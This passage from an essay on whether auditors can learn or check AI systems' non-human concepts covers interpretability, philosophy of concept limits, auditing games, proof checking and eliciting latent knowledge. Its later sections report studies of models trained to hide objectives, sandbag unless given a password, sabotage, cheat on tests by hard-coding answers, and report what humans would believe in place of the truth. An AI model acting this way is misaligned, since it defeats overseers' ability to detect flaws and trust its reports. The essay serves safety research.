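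The researchers then asked the model to describe each word. Its training had included no descriptions, so a sensible answer would mean it could put into English something it had learned only from examples. They tested the descriptions by "plug-in evaluation", replacing the new word in the prompt with the model's description and measuring the effect on its answers. Long descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, while the best single-word synonym for each concept closed 39%.

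The averages hide some large differences between how well the model could use a new word and how well it could explain it. One new word, which made the model use the word "like" unusually often, closed the gap completely, but the model's description of it closed only 32% of the gap.

A description can also work for reasons that people can't see. When Hewitt's team asked Gemma for synonyms of the word that produced single-sentence answers, it included "lack" among its suggestions. When they then asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median length of answers from Gemini-2.5-Flash, a different Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. The team calls such words machine-only synonyms.

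The example of "lack" is a warning to auditors about plug-in evaluation. The test measures whether a description has the right effect on a model, but an auditor needs a description that has the right effect on a person. These effects can differ, as the word for wrong answers shows. Gemma described the answers that this word produces as incomplete, incoherent or full of missing words, and called them "a digital shrug". Someone who read this would expect broken sentences and might not watch for a fluent answer that was false. Yet the long description tested for this word closed 127% of the gap, so it produced answers even more wrong than the training examples.

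A better test for auditing would be to give people the description and see whether it helps them predict how the model will answer new questions.

These experiments also began with concepts that people already had. Training a word requires examples, and the researchers produced theirs by asking a language model for flattering or short answers. A later experiment came closer to a machine's concept. The team trained a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability, a property that people cannot easily see in a text. They could combine this word with others for shorter answers and for answers with numbers. A few examples in the prompt generally failed to control the property. The new word let people ask for such answers without teaching them to recognise one.

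### Learning through dialogue

A learner can't ask questions of a description or a set of examples. Schut and colleagues suggest that grandmasters might learn more if they could play their own move against AlphaZero and see how it replies, since learners often benefit most from finding out why their own answer was wrong. In her thesis, Schut argues more generally that explanations should be exchanges in which people can ask for clarification, try unusual cases and object.

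Been Kim, John Hewitt, Neel Nanda and colleagues developed this idea for language models in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025). In agentic interpretability, a model talks with a person, works out what they already understand, and adapts its explanations to fit, as a good teacher does. Kim and colleagues hope people could learn superhuman concepts this way and so avoid falling further behind the systems they use.

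They also acknowledge limitations. A conversation covers only what comes up in it, so it gives a less complete picture than inspecting the network might. The method is hard to evaluate because the person's replies are part of it, and another person would have had a different conversation. It also relies on a cooperative model, which makes it less suitable for high-stakes safety work in which the model may be deceptive, and auditing may be work of that kind.

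The two forms of dialogue differ in how easily a learner can check the answers. A grandmaster can test AlphaZero's evaluation of a position by playing the position out. But when a language model explains what one of its internal features means, the explanation is more output from the system under audit, so the learner needs other evidence that it is true.

### Passing the concept on

An audit that depends on four exceptional people would be fragile, so it matters whether those who learn a concept can teach it to others. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries in Human Populations* (2025), Levin Brinkmann and colleagues report an experiment in which participants could understand a strategy that a machine had discovered, pass it on to the next group and preserve it. They propose three conditions for this to happen: people would be unlikely to find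 the strategy themselves, they can learn it, and it gives them a clear advantage.

The last condition could be a problem for auditing. People who copy a strategy that earns more points benefit from it, and they can tell from their scores whether they copied it correctly. But someone who learned a concept that a system uses to decide whom to trust, for example, might see no benefit. Errors could then accumulate as one auditor taught the next. Chess players had a strong incentive to study engines, and Schut describes how engines have changed their match preparation, but few concepts inside a language model will attract that much voluntary practice.

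### Can a pupil audit the teacher?

Schut argues that when the aim is to advance human knowledge, a concept's usefulness to people can matter more than its faithfulness to the model. Someone who learns a good idea from AlphaZero benefits even if AlphaZero's own concept is slightly different. For an auditor, faithfulness has to matter more. However useful the auditor's version of a concept is, it will lead to wrong predictions in the cases where it differs from the system's.

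Even if people learned a machine's concept perfectly, that would not be a reason to trust the concept. In the AlphaZero study, the program supplied the examples, the correct answers and the standard of success. People who learn under those conditions will learn the program's mistakes too. For example, the Go program KataGo misjudged surrounded rings of stones. If someone in 2022 had trained people to evaluate such positions by showing them KataGo's estimates, and then scored them by how often they agreed with it, the best pupils would have learned to call a doomed group safe.

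A deceptive system could do more damage by choosing examples that teach a harmless concept overlapping with the one it uses. Similarly, a feature's strongest examples can suggest too narrow a label. To guard against such deception, auditors would have to choose the test cases themselves, preferably from situations the system had no part in selecting.

Learning a concept can still help them do that. The grandmaster who understands why Black's pawn move matters can set up the position with and without it, and use a different chess program to check whether the queen sacrifice works in each. The auditor would then use the concept to test the system, but get the answer from outside the system, as the rules of Go made possible for KataGo.

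Researchers could measure this ability directly by repeating the AlphaZero experiment with some positions in which other evidence shows that the program's preferred move is a mistake. They could count how often players reject that move before and after the teaching. If the teaching made players better at finding AlphaZero's good moves but also more willing to accept its bad ones, they would have learned from the program but become worse at auditing it.

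## Are there concepts that no human could learn?

The grandmasters failed to improve on five of the 13 AlphaZero concepts they studied. With so few puzzles, nobody can tell whether any amount of practice would have helped. A longer course would leave the same doubt about any concept they still had not learned. Philosophers have instead asked what would have to be true of the human mind for it to be unable to learn a concept. Their original examples are bats, consciousness and foreign languages, and not all of their reasoning applies to neural networks.

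### Arguments for a limit

Thomas Nagel (1974), in *What is it like to be a bat?*, argued that some facts lie beyond human concepts. Most bats perceive the world mainly by echolocation. A person who imagines hanging upside down and catching insects in their mouth is imagining only how it would feel for a person to behave like a bat. Nagel thinks the bat's own experience has a specific character that people cannot conceive. In reply to anyone who doubts that such facts can exist, he imagines Martians who cannot conceive of human experience. If they concluded that it has no specific character, we would know they were wrong.

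Nagel distinguishes concepts that humans could never learn from those they lack only through bad luck. If the Black Death had killed everyone, nobody would have discovered transfinite numbers (the sizes of infinite sets), although people were capable of understanding them. But humans could never understand a bat's experience, even if the species lasted forever, because human minds do not have the right structure.

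The argument needs two premises. The first is that a fact can exist even if no person could ever state it. The second, which applies only to experiences, is that nobody can grasp an experience without being sufficiently like the creature that has it. Nagel writes that a Martian without sight could understand lightning as a physical event but could never understand the human concept of it.

An auditor usually needs to understand something that, like lightning, people can study from the outside. A network that tells men's retinas from women's is sorting photographs, and people can study what is in them. Pierucci and colleagues give the example of electronic noses, which represent smells by the joint response of an array of gas sensors. People have no such sense, but a chemist can still measure the gases.

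Colin McGinn argues more generally in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989) that we should expect minds to have different limits, because they are products of biology. He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot let it grasp that property. A monkey can understand things that a rat cannot, and people can understand electrons, which monkeys presumably cannot. He sees no reason to assume that human minds are an exception.

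He also describes a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived. It could never think about atoms, yet it might notice that the behaviour of matter needed explaining. A mind can recognise a problem whose answer it cannot grasp, much as an auditor can find that a model's named features do not explain its behaviour.

McGinn's main example is how the brain produces consciousness. He argues that some natural property of the brain must explain it, and that people could look for this property by introspection or by studying the brain. Introspection reveals experiences but not how they depend on the brain. Studying the brain, he argues, reveals only more physical properties, which don't explain the experiences.

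Even if this argument works, it shows closure only for consciousness. The comparison with monkeys applies more widely but is weaker, because monkeys do not write, build instruments or teach one another physics. People have used all of these to get past limits that once looked permanent. McGinn accepts that John Locke was apparently wrong to think the true science of matter would always be beyond us. The philosopher Uriah Kriegel objects that it makes no sense to say we understand a problem but could never, even in principle, understand its solution. *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism* (2017) defends McGinn against Kriegel's criticisms.

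In *Modularity of Mind*, Jerry Fodor (1983) uses "epistemic boundedness" for the idea that the mind has built-in limits on the problems people can solve. Such limits could arise because a mind can consider only hypotheses that its concepts can express. If something in the mind restricts which concepts we can acquire, there are some hypotheses we will never be able to consider.

One reply is that people also acquire concepts by relying on experts and instruments. Most people who talk about quarks, for example, depend on physicists to know what the word refers to. But a machine-unique concept has no human experts, so an auditor would have to rely on the system under audit, and could then refer to the concept without being able to judge it.

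### Could anyone recognise an untranslatable concept?

Donald Davidson (1974) asks in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* what could count as evidence of a way of thinking wholly alien to ours. A conceptual scheme is a system of categories for making sense of the world. Davidson identifies a scheme with a language, or with a set of languages that translate into one another. A completely different scheme would then be a language that nobody could translate into ours.

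To recognise an untranslatable alien language as a language, we would need some test other than translation. Davidson considers two. The first is whether it organises the world or our experience. But organising a closet means arranging the things in it, and to say what things the alien language arranges, we would have to pick them out in our own terms. The second is whether it fits all the evidence, which he argues means no more than that it is true. An alien language would then be "largely true but not translatable". He thinks this description fails because we don't understand truth, as applied to a language, independently of translation.

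He also considers a chain of translators. Suppose we can translate Saturnian, and the Saturnians tell us that they can translate Plutonian, which we cannot. Our only evidence for their claim is our translation of Saturnian, so we might reasonably suspect that we mistranslated them. An auditor would be in a similar position if an AI system reported, in fluent English, that it had a concept no human could understand.

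The argument assumes that concepts are tied to language, which is doubtful for neural networks. Researchers can record and alter a network's activations, so they can gather evidence that it draws a distinction before they translate anything. Davidson could call what they find a mechanism rather than a concept, but an untranslated mechanism can still make a system dangerous. Philosophers also dispute his view of human languages. *Schemes and Rudiments* argues that his requirement that all languages translate into one another conflicts with how people acquire languages and how languages evolve.

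Davidson accepts that a word in one language may have no match in another, because we can make sense of the failure when we have translated everything around it. A model with thousands of familiar features and one feature that nobody can translate would fit this description, and this is the situation an auditor is most likely to face.

His method of interpretation could mislead an auditor, though. He argues that to understand other people, we must assume they are right about most things and choose translations that maximise agreement with us. An auditor who treated a network this way could give a feature the nearest human label and dismiss any mismatches as the network's errors.

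### Deutsch on universal explanation

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch defends the much stronger claim that people can understand anything that has an explanation. He reasons partly from computers. Given enough time and memory, any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, and a person with enough paper can carry out the same steps by hand. On his view, another mind could therefore think faster than ours or hold more in memory, which people can make up for by building tools, but it could not have a kind of understanding that is closed to us.

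This also assumes that a mind able to carry out any computation can understand whatever the computation achieves. A story in Cappelen and Dever (2021), *Making AI Intelligible*, shows why that is doubtful. Lucie, a fictional borrower, wants to know why an AI system gave her a credit score of 550. The bank lets her watch the calculation pass through ten layers of 128 neurons, with about 150,000 connections. She could do each step herself, but the bank tells her that the whole calculation is too long and complicated for anyone to understand. Even someone who could hold all the numbers in their head might not learn what had lowered her score.

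Deutsch is talking about good explanations, so he does not claim that tracing every step is enough to understand a computation. But the universality of computers does not show that every computation has an explanation people can grasp.

### Learning a concept one cannot yet express

Fodor also raised a puzzle about learning. If people learn concepts by testing hypotheses, they must already be able to express each hypothesis, so it seems they could never learn a fundamentally new concept. The psychologist Susan Carey argues in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) that children do learn such concepts. Her best-known example is counting.

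Infants can keep track of three or four separate objects and can roughly compare larger groups, but neither ability lets them represent exactly seven. Many two-year-olds can recite the first few number words, yet grab a random handful when someone asks for three toys. They learn what "one" means, then "two" some months later, and "three" some months after that. At around three and a half or four, they work out that each word in the list means one more than the word before it. The process usually takes a year or more, and the children have adults around them who already understand numbers.

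Carey uses the term "bootstrapping" for the way a child memorises the number words as placeholders, whose order later helps to give them meaning. A new word could serve as a similar placeholder for a machine's concept. Some concepts take longer to learn than number. Many schoolchildren use a single idea that mixes weight with density, and even specially designed lessons do not help all of them to separate the two.

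Critics, including Lance Rips and colleagues, doubt that bootstrapping creates a new concept. A child who knows that each number word means one more than the last could still think that the numbers eventually start again, like the hours on a clock. They conclude that she must already have some further idea of number. Even if they are right, children who could not express an idea at two can use it at four, so if an auditor cannot express a concept now, that is poor evidence that it cannot be learned.

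Children also learn numbers from people who have the concept, but a machine-unique concept has no human teachers. Without teachers, conceptual change can take generations. Carey and Marianne Wiser studied the experimenters of a mid-seventeenth-century Florentine academy, who had thermometers but did not distinguish heat from temperature. Joseph Black drew that distinction clearly about a hundred years later.

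### More distinctions than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that some distinctions escape description altogether. They treat a model's possible internal states as a set Z. Each way of dividing the states in two corresponds to a subset of Z, so the set of all such distinctions is the power set P(Z). A description is a finite string of symbols. Someone could, in principle, put all finite strings in one numbered list, so there are at most as many descriptions as whole numbers. If Z is infinite, Cantor's theorem gives

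|P(Z)| > |Z| ≥ number of descriptions

Some distinctions therefore have no finite description.

The result is correct, but it applies to anything that communicates in finite strings, including another AI system, not just to humans.

There is also good reason to think that no real model uses an indescribable distinction. A model's code and weights are a finite string, so any distinction the model computes has a finite description. For example, whether a feature exceeds some threshold can be described as the result of running the code with those weights and comparing the feature's value to the threshold.

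Real networks also store activations with limited precision, so Z is finite. With N states there are 2^N distinctions, and a list of the states on one side of the line would describe any of them. The difficulty is now the length of the list, which needs one bit per state to mark whether that state is included. The list would take up 8 kilobytes for a single 16-bit activation, half a gigabyte for two, and about 35 terabytes for three. For 17, it would need more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe.

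Most of these distinctions have no description much shorter than the full list, because there are far fewer short strings than distinctions. Fewer than one in 500 can have a description at least ten bits shorter.

The distinctions that a trained model draws are exceptions, because the model itself is a far shorter description of them. A model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 14 gigabytes, which is still too long to be useful as an explanation. If each byte were a letter, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 18 years without a break to read it.

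Auditors need to know how far an accurate description of a feature can be shortened. The experiment that labelled Gemma's features allowed 20 words, and natural language autoencoders use fewer than 500 tokens. A feature that neither method can describe accurately might still have an accurate description three pages long, or it might need 3,000 pages. No experiment so far distinguishes these cases. A short description can also be hard to understand. For example, a one-line definition in advanced mathematics can take years of preparation.

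### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is a conjecture that people can understand AI systems. In its strong form, the conjecture is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence that has "implicit explanatory knowledge within some explanatory complexity class". The weak form covers only most of the important behaviour. If either form is true, a neural network should have few or no concepts that are both vital to what it does and beyond human understanding.

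They acknowledge that they give no arguments for the conjecture, and they invite others to formalise it and then prove or refute it. They also don't define the explanatory complexity class. Until someone does, nobody can say which systems the principle covers, and a defender could dismiss any counterexample by putting the system in a different class.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that interpretability research depends on at least the weak form of the principle, because it is unclear how researchers could proceed without understanding most of a model's concepts. That gives researchers a reason to hope the principle is true, but it is not evidence for it. The weak form would also reassure an auditor less than it would a scientist, since a dangerous concept could be among those that people cannot understand.

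Even the strong form assumes that people have enough time, concise explanations, memory devices and other cognitive tools. It implies that suitable explanations exist, but not that anyone will find them by a given date.

### Unlearnable or too slow to learn

A concept can be out of reach for several reasons, and only some are permanent. *Epistemic boundedness* (1993) distinguishes the limit Fodor discusses, where a mind lacks the concepts to express a hypothesis, from syntactic, abductive and implementational limits. For example, a person might have the necessary concepts but never think of the right hypothesis, or have too little memory to work through it. The paper also compares the limits of individuals with those of societies. A team of auditors might understand a system that no member could understand alone, although someone would still have to judge how the parts interact.

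*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* describes a thought experiment in which a modern physicist arrives in the year 500 with some electronics and tries to explain how they work. Humans can learn the physicist's concepts. But knowing that people could understand the electronics after another fourteen centuries of science would not help an official who had a month to decide whether the devices were safe.

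For an auditor with six weeks, a concept that takes a year to learn is no more useful than one that nobody could ever learn. If the developer replaces the model within that year, the auditor may finish learning a concept that the new model does not use.

The difference between a concept that is slow to learn and one that is unlearnable matters more for long-term planning. Better explanations or a few trained specialists could make a slow-to-learn concept available for later audits, but that effort would be wasted if the concept were unlearnable. Auditors cannot wait to find out which it is, because however many attempts to teach a concept fail, a better teacher might still have succeeded.

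Auditors can measure how quickly people learn a concept by teaching it to a group and testing the group every week on predicting what the system will do in new cases. If the scores are not rising fast enough to reach a useful level before the deadline, the auditors have to plan an audit that does not depend on understanding the concept.

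## What can be checked in an AI system without sharing its concepts?

Auditors who cannot learn a system's concepts in time can still inspect a random sample of its features and report how many look harmful. Suppose a system has 10,000 features, and an auditor examines 500 chosen at random and finds none that look harmful. If a fraction p of the features were harmful, the chance of drawing none would be about (1 − p)^500, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/500. The auditor can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 60 of the 10,000 features are harmful.

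That figure assumes the auditor recognises every harmful feature they look at. If they recognise one only with probability r, the bound becomes

harmful features ≤ 10,000 × 3 / (500 × r)

The bound rises from 60 to 600 when r = 0.1, and to 10,000 when r = 0.006. The system has only 10,000 features, so in the second case a clean sample doesn't rule anything out.

Examining more features does not make up for a low r. An auditor who examined all 10,000 features with r = 0.1 and found nothing could still have missed 28 harmful ones, or almost 300 with r = 0.01. Even these figures are too low for an auditor who lacks a concept, because they are calculated as if each harmful feature were a separate chance to notice something. Someone who lacks the concept will probably miss every feature that depends on it, and miss them all again on a second look.

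### Auditing games

To estimate r, researchers need systems whose flaws they already know, so they build the flaws in. In an auditing game, a red team gives a model a hidden flaw, and a blue team tries to find it without knowing what it is.

Later games are based on one that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. Their red team trained a language model to exploit known biases in a reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. The blue teams used behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data, according to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The team that failed had no access to the training data. One team's failure is weak evidence that auditors need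 this access, but it matters for outside auditors, who may not have it either.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes giving the same game to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so these rates may overstate their ability.

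Those games included no harmless models, so they could not measure false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included both harmless models and sandbaggers, which conceal their abilities during a test. The red team prepared two models that underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, and three harmless ones with distracting habits such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the blue team had classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and labelling all three harmless models as sandbaggers. With permission to train the models and another 80 person-hours, it classified two correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

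The blue team found that training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance, so a developer could remove this kind of sandbagging without first detecting it. Password-locked models may be easier to fix this way than models that sandbag for reasons of their own.

An auditor did much better in a game at Anthropic in January 2026. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An AI agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a human researcher classified all five models correctly within two hours. But this task was easier than Taylor's because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

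*AuditBench* is larger, with 56 models and 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which generated varied passages for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The scoring was generous, since the investigator could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right.

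Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The rate was 22.2% on the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and received stronger training against confessing.

One failure in *AuditBench* resembles that of the right-handers who read a list of left-handers' problems and did not see the theme. A model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that simply returned the expected test answers. Sparse-autoencoder features pointed to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and never tested for cheating, even though cheating is an ordinary idea.

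In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant the same harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models. They adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often, but the success of four interpretability methods still varied widely with the training method. The quirks were often harder to find when the researchers blended them into a stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how a real flaw would arise. They were generally much harder to find in models that had learned them from another model's output.

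### Flaws that nobody planted

Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Google's Gemma model had to explain a short program with a function called randomNum, whose inputs were named "max" and "min". It gave the wrong range of results in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the error in 1 of 30. The misleading names apparently caused the mistake.

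The researchers collected thousands of behaviours like this and tested whether interpretability tools help to predict them. They gave an AI agent a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and the agent estimated how likely the change was to alter the behaviour. The agent did no better with sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders or activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations) than with the conversation alone. All three tools had helped in earlier auditing games.

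The natural language autoencoders usually described both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but they described the first as causing the second for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect. The agent was not allowed to experiment on the model, so the result is not evidence against methods that alter activations. It does give reason to doubt that methods that succeed in auditing games will also succeed on ordinary models, even where people have all the concepts they need.

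### Why planted objectives cannot measure r for machine-unique concepts

A red team normally has to describe a flaw or recognise examples of it in order to plant it, and a judge scores the game by comparing the blue team's guess with the red team's description. Every flaw in these games therefore involves concepts that people have. A blue team could win every game and still have an r close to zero for a machine-unique concept.

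The success of an audit seems to depend heavily on what the model puts into words. *How to train your model organism* (October 2026) reports how often models with a planted bias explicitly used that bias in their written reasoning. The more often a model did so, the more often an AI auditor that could only converse with it found the bias (correlation 0.79). A model might have no words for a machine-unique concept, so its written reasoning could contain much less evidence of that concept for an auditor to find.

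Even studies of natural behaviour tend to leave such cases out. Karvonen and colleagues excluded behaviours that changed for no apparent reason, such as when a small edit to a prompt changed a character's name from "Sarah" to "Anna". They did not expect anyone to predict these changes from any property of the model that people can currently describe. Most such changes may be noise, but a distinction that people lack could produce changes that look exactly the same. Including these cases did not change the study's main conclusions.

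Researchers could get closer to measuring r by planting a trigger that they can label but cannot see. For example, they could train an image model to misbehave only on photographs of women's retinas. Medical records would supply the labels, and most auditors would see no difference between women's and men's retinas. The judge would score auditors on predicting the model's response to new photographs, so nobody would need to describe the visual cue. This would still measure r only for one distinction that the researchers chose, not for a concept that a system had formed by itself.

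### Checking results instead of concepts

An auditor does not need to know r if they can check directly whether the system's answers are right. Schwartz (2022), in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, gives an example from particle physics. Neural networks identify top quarks from their decay products significantly better than methods based on physicists' knowledge do. Researchers can extract a few familiar quantities from such a network, but the network always performs better than those quantities do alone. Schwartz argues that this unexplained margin is the source of the network's power, and that people should not expect to understand it.

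Physicists can count a particle-identifying network's errors without sharing its concepts, because they train it on simulated collisions in which they know what particle was present. But the count applies only to collisions like the simulated ones. Similarly, the Go program KataGo had an excellent record in ordinary games, but that record was no evidence of how well it handled surrounded rings of stones.

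A mathematical proof covers every case, including those nobody has tried. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel tests each step against fixed rules of logic. If the kernel accepts the proof and has no bug, the theorem follows from the stated definitions and axioms, whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof.

An AI system could therefore invent a notion that no mathematician understands, define it inside a proof and use it for thousands of lines. The kernel would check the definition and every step that used it, and a mathematician could rely on the theorem without learning the notion. In October 2026 OpenAI released a set of mathematics manuscripts from one of its models, many of them with Lean proofs. If a manuscript has a complete Lean proof, readers can confirm the formal theorem without following the argument.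 Someone still has to judge the reasoning in the other manuscripts.

The guarantee covers only the formal statement, so someone has to understand what that statement means. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 for natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook can change its meaning. A theorem can also be empty. No number is both greater than 10 and less than 5, so any claim about all such numbers is true, and the kernel will accept a proof of it. The reader also has to check that the proof does not assume an extra axiom that makes the result trivial. If the theorem's statement uses the AI's new concept, the reader has to understand that concept too.

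Proof checking lets auditors do without the machine's concepts only if they can state exactly what they want in their own, and writing that statement is the difficult part. An engineer could state precisely that a program never changes files outside a certain folder, and a proof of this would hold no matter what concepts an AI system had used to write the program. Nobody has a comparable definition of "never deceives its users". Any statement will also leave out kinds of harm that no one has thought of.

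### Eliciting latent knowledge

When an auditor can't check a result directly, they might ask the system about it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, explain why this may fail even if the system has the answer. They describe an AI that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that chooses actions whose predicted results look good to people. Some of those actions could tamper with the cameras. In the standard example, a thief steals a diamond and makes the camera feed show it still in place. The prediction model may represent the theft even though people watching the screen can't see it.

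Researchers could train a reporter, a component that reads the model's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would reward it for correct answers in cases that people can judge. The trouble is that two very different reporters would do equally well. A direct translator, D, reports what the model represents. A human simulator, S, reports what a person would conclude from the evidence they can see. If T is the set of training cases, and people are right about all of them, then

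D(x) = S(x) for every case x in T

Any score based on the answers is therefore the same for both. Their answers differ only where people would be fooled. Adding such cases to the training data would make things worse, because people would label them according to their own mistaken beliefs, and training would reward the simulator for matching those labels.

Training does not favor true answers over answers that match what people already believe, as Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains. Asking the reporter, the part of the system trained to answer questions, whether it is honest doesn't help, because a reporter that only predicts what a human would believe would also answer yes.

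ARC, the research organisation that published the 2021 report, describes the core difficulty as mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The problem can arise even if the AI has no wish to deceive, since a reporter could learn to simulate people if that were the easier way to get the training answers right.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. The paper uses the example of an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Developers can reward correct answers about those measurements, but they cannot directly reward correct answers about sunshine, which nobody measured but the AI may be able to infer.

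Under the theorem, such training could still produce an honest system, but the developers could not be certain of this from its training record. The theorem does not rule out strategies that select a system by something other than its behaviour, such as its internal structure. Friedl and colleagues apply their results both to systems that act and to systems that only answer questions, such as Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI".

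### Proposed ways to get honest answers

*ELK prize results*, from ARC's contest for solutions, describes a group of proposals that reward a reporter when its answers depend on what is really happening. If the diamond is safe in one situation and stolen in another, but both look the same on camera, a human simulator has to give the same answer in both, while a direct translator can give different answers. Training could therefore reward different answers. But a reporter could also earn that reward by varying its answers with some irrelevant hidden detail, and people could not tell, because both situations look the same to them.

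Another approach is to search a network's activations for truth without using human labels. Burns and colleagues (2022) looked for directions with the logical properties of truth, for example that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites this as evidence that models often contain relevant knowledge before they reliably express it. But a direction that tracks what people would believe could pass the same test, because people's beliefs can also be consistent.

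*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a language model with evaluators of varying quality and telling it which evaluator's standard applies. People would then ask the model for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator, better than any used in training. This depends on the model correctly extrapolating to what a perfectly informed evaluator would accept, but it might learn only what a slightly more careful human would accept.

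A more modest approach is to take the labels from experiments rather than people's beliefs. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether changing a prompt would change their own behaviour, and found the correct answers by making the change. A model that gave the answer people expected would be marked wrong whenever people were wrong. The training improved predictions on new behaviours and in a different kind of test, though training models to explain their behaviour in words gave mixed results. The approach works only for questions that an experiment can settle, so it would not show whether a model answers honestly about a theft that nobody can detect.

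Friedl and colleagues still present the general problem as unsolved. Even a complete solution would not fully cover machine-unique concepts, because an auditor has to know what to ask, and an honest reporter might have no human words for the answer. An auditor could instead ask about consequences, such as whether anyone will be hurt or lose money. If the reporter could be trusted, its answers might be enough to judge a plan whose reasoning the auditor could not follow.

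### AI systems as auditors

A second AI system can help an auditor because it can do far more testing than a person and may have concepts that people lack. If separately trained models share some machine-unique concepts, an AI auditor could have a higher r for those concepts than any human does.

The evidence so far concerns the first benefit. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people tried to make an AI system fail in specified ways. Their average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2% with AI assistance. Thirty people did better with assistance, six did worse, and the other 35 never succeeded either way.

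More testing also produces more material, which makes evidence easier to miss. In Treutlein and colleagues' game, the AI agent's overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Conversations with the other two contained clear sabotage and even statements of intent. The agent usually flagged these in its notes on each conversation but left them out of the report. The human found them by reading the conversations with the highest scores for worrying behaviour. The same agent would have caught all three saboteurs if the harmless models had misbehaved as little as Anthropic's released models.

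An AI auditor's tests also reflect what people told it to look for. One tool in *AuditBench* started its conversations from 106 written instructions, many about high-stakes sabotage. Investigators who read its summaries then questioned the models only about a third as often as investigators who did not have them. Half of those who read the summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from them, such as self-preservation. They did slightly worse overall than investigators who could only chat. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) also finds that what an automated auditor elicits can depend on the context people give it.

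A second auditor adds little if it misses the same flaws as the first. Suppose two auditors each miss a certain flaw 90% of the time. If their failures are independent, both will miss it 81% of the time, but if they fail on the same cases, the figure stays at 90%. An auditor built from the same model as the system under audit, or trained on much the same data, may fail on many of the same cases. It may also have the flaw itself and so fail to flag it.

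Someone also has to check that the AI auditor is reliable. Like a human auditor's record, its record in auditing games only measures how well it finds flaws that people can describe. If a third AI system checks the second, someone still has to check the third.

People can more safely rely on an AI auditor's work when it produces evidence they can check themselves. If the auditor finds a prompt that makes a model delete someone's files, anyone can run the prompt and see whether the model deletes them. The finding is valid even if the auditor is unreliable, much as a Lean proof is valid whoever wrote it. A report that the auditor found nothing comes with no such evidence, so its value depends entirely on how reliable the auditor is.

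A reader's comment on Anthropic's post suggests testing whether an auditor would report a flaw that it shares by having the models with planted flaws audit copies of themselves. If they found an unaltered model's faults but missed their own, developers would have a reason not to use closely related models to audit one another. Passing the test would not show that they would report flaws people cannot describe, because people could describe the planted ones.
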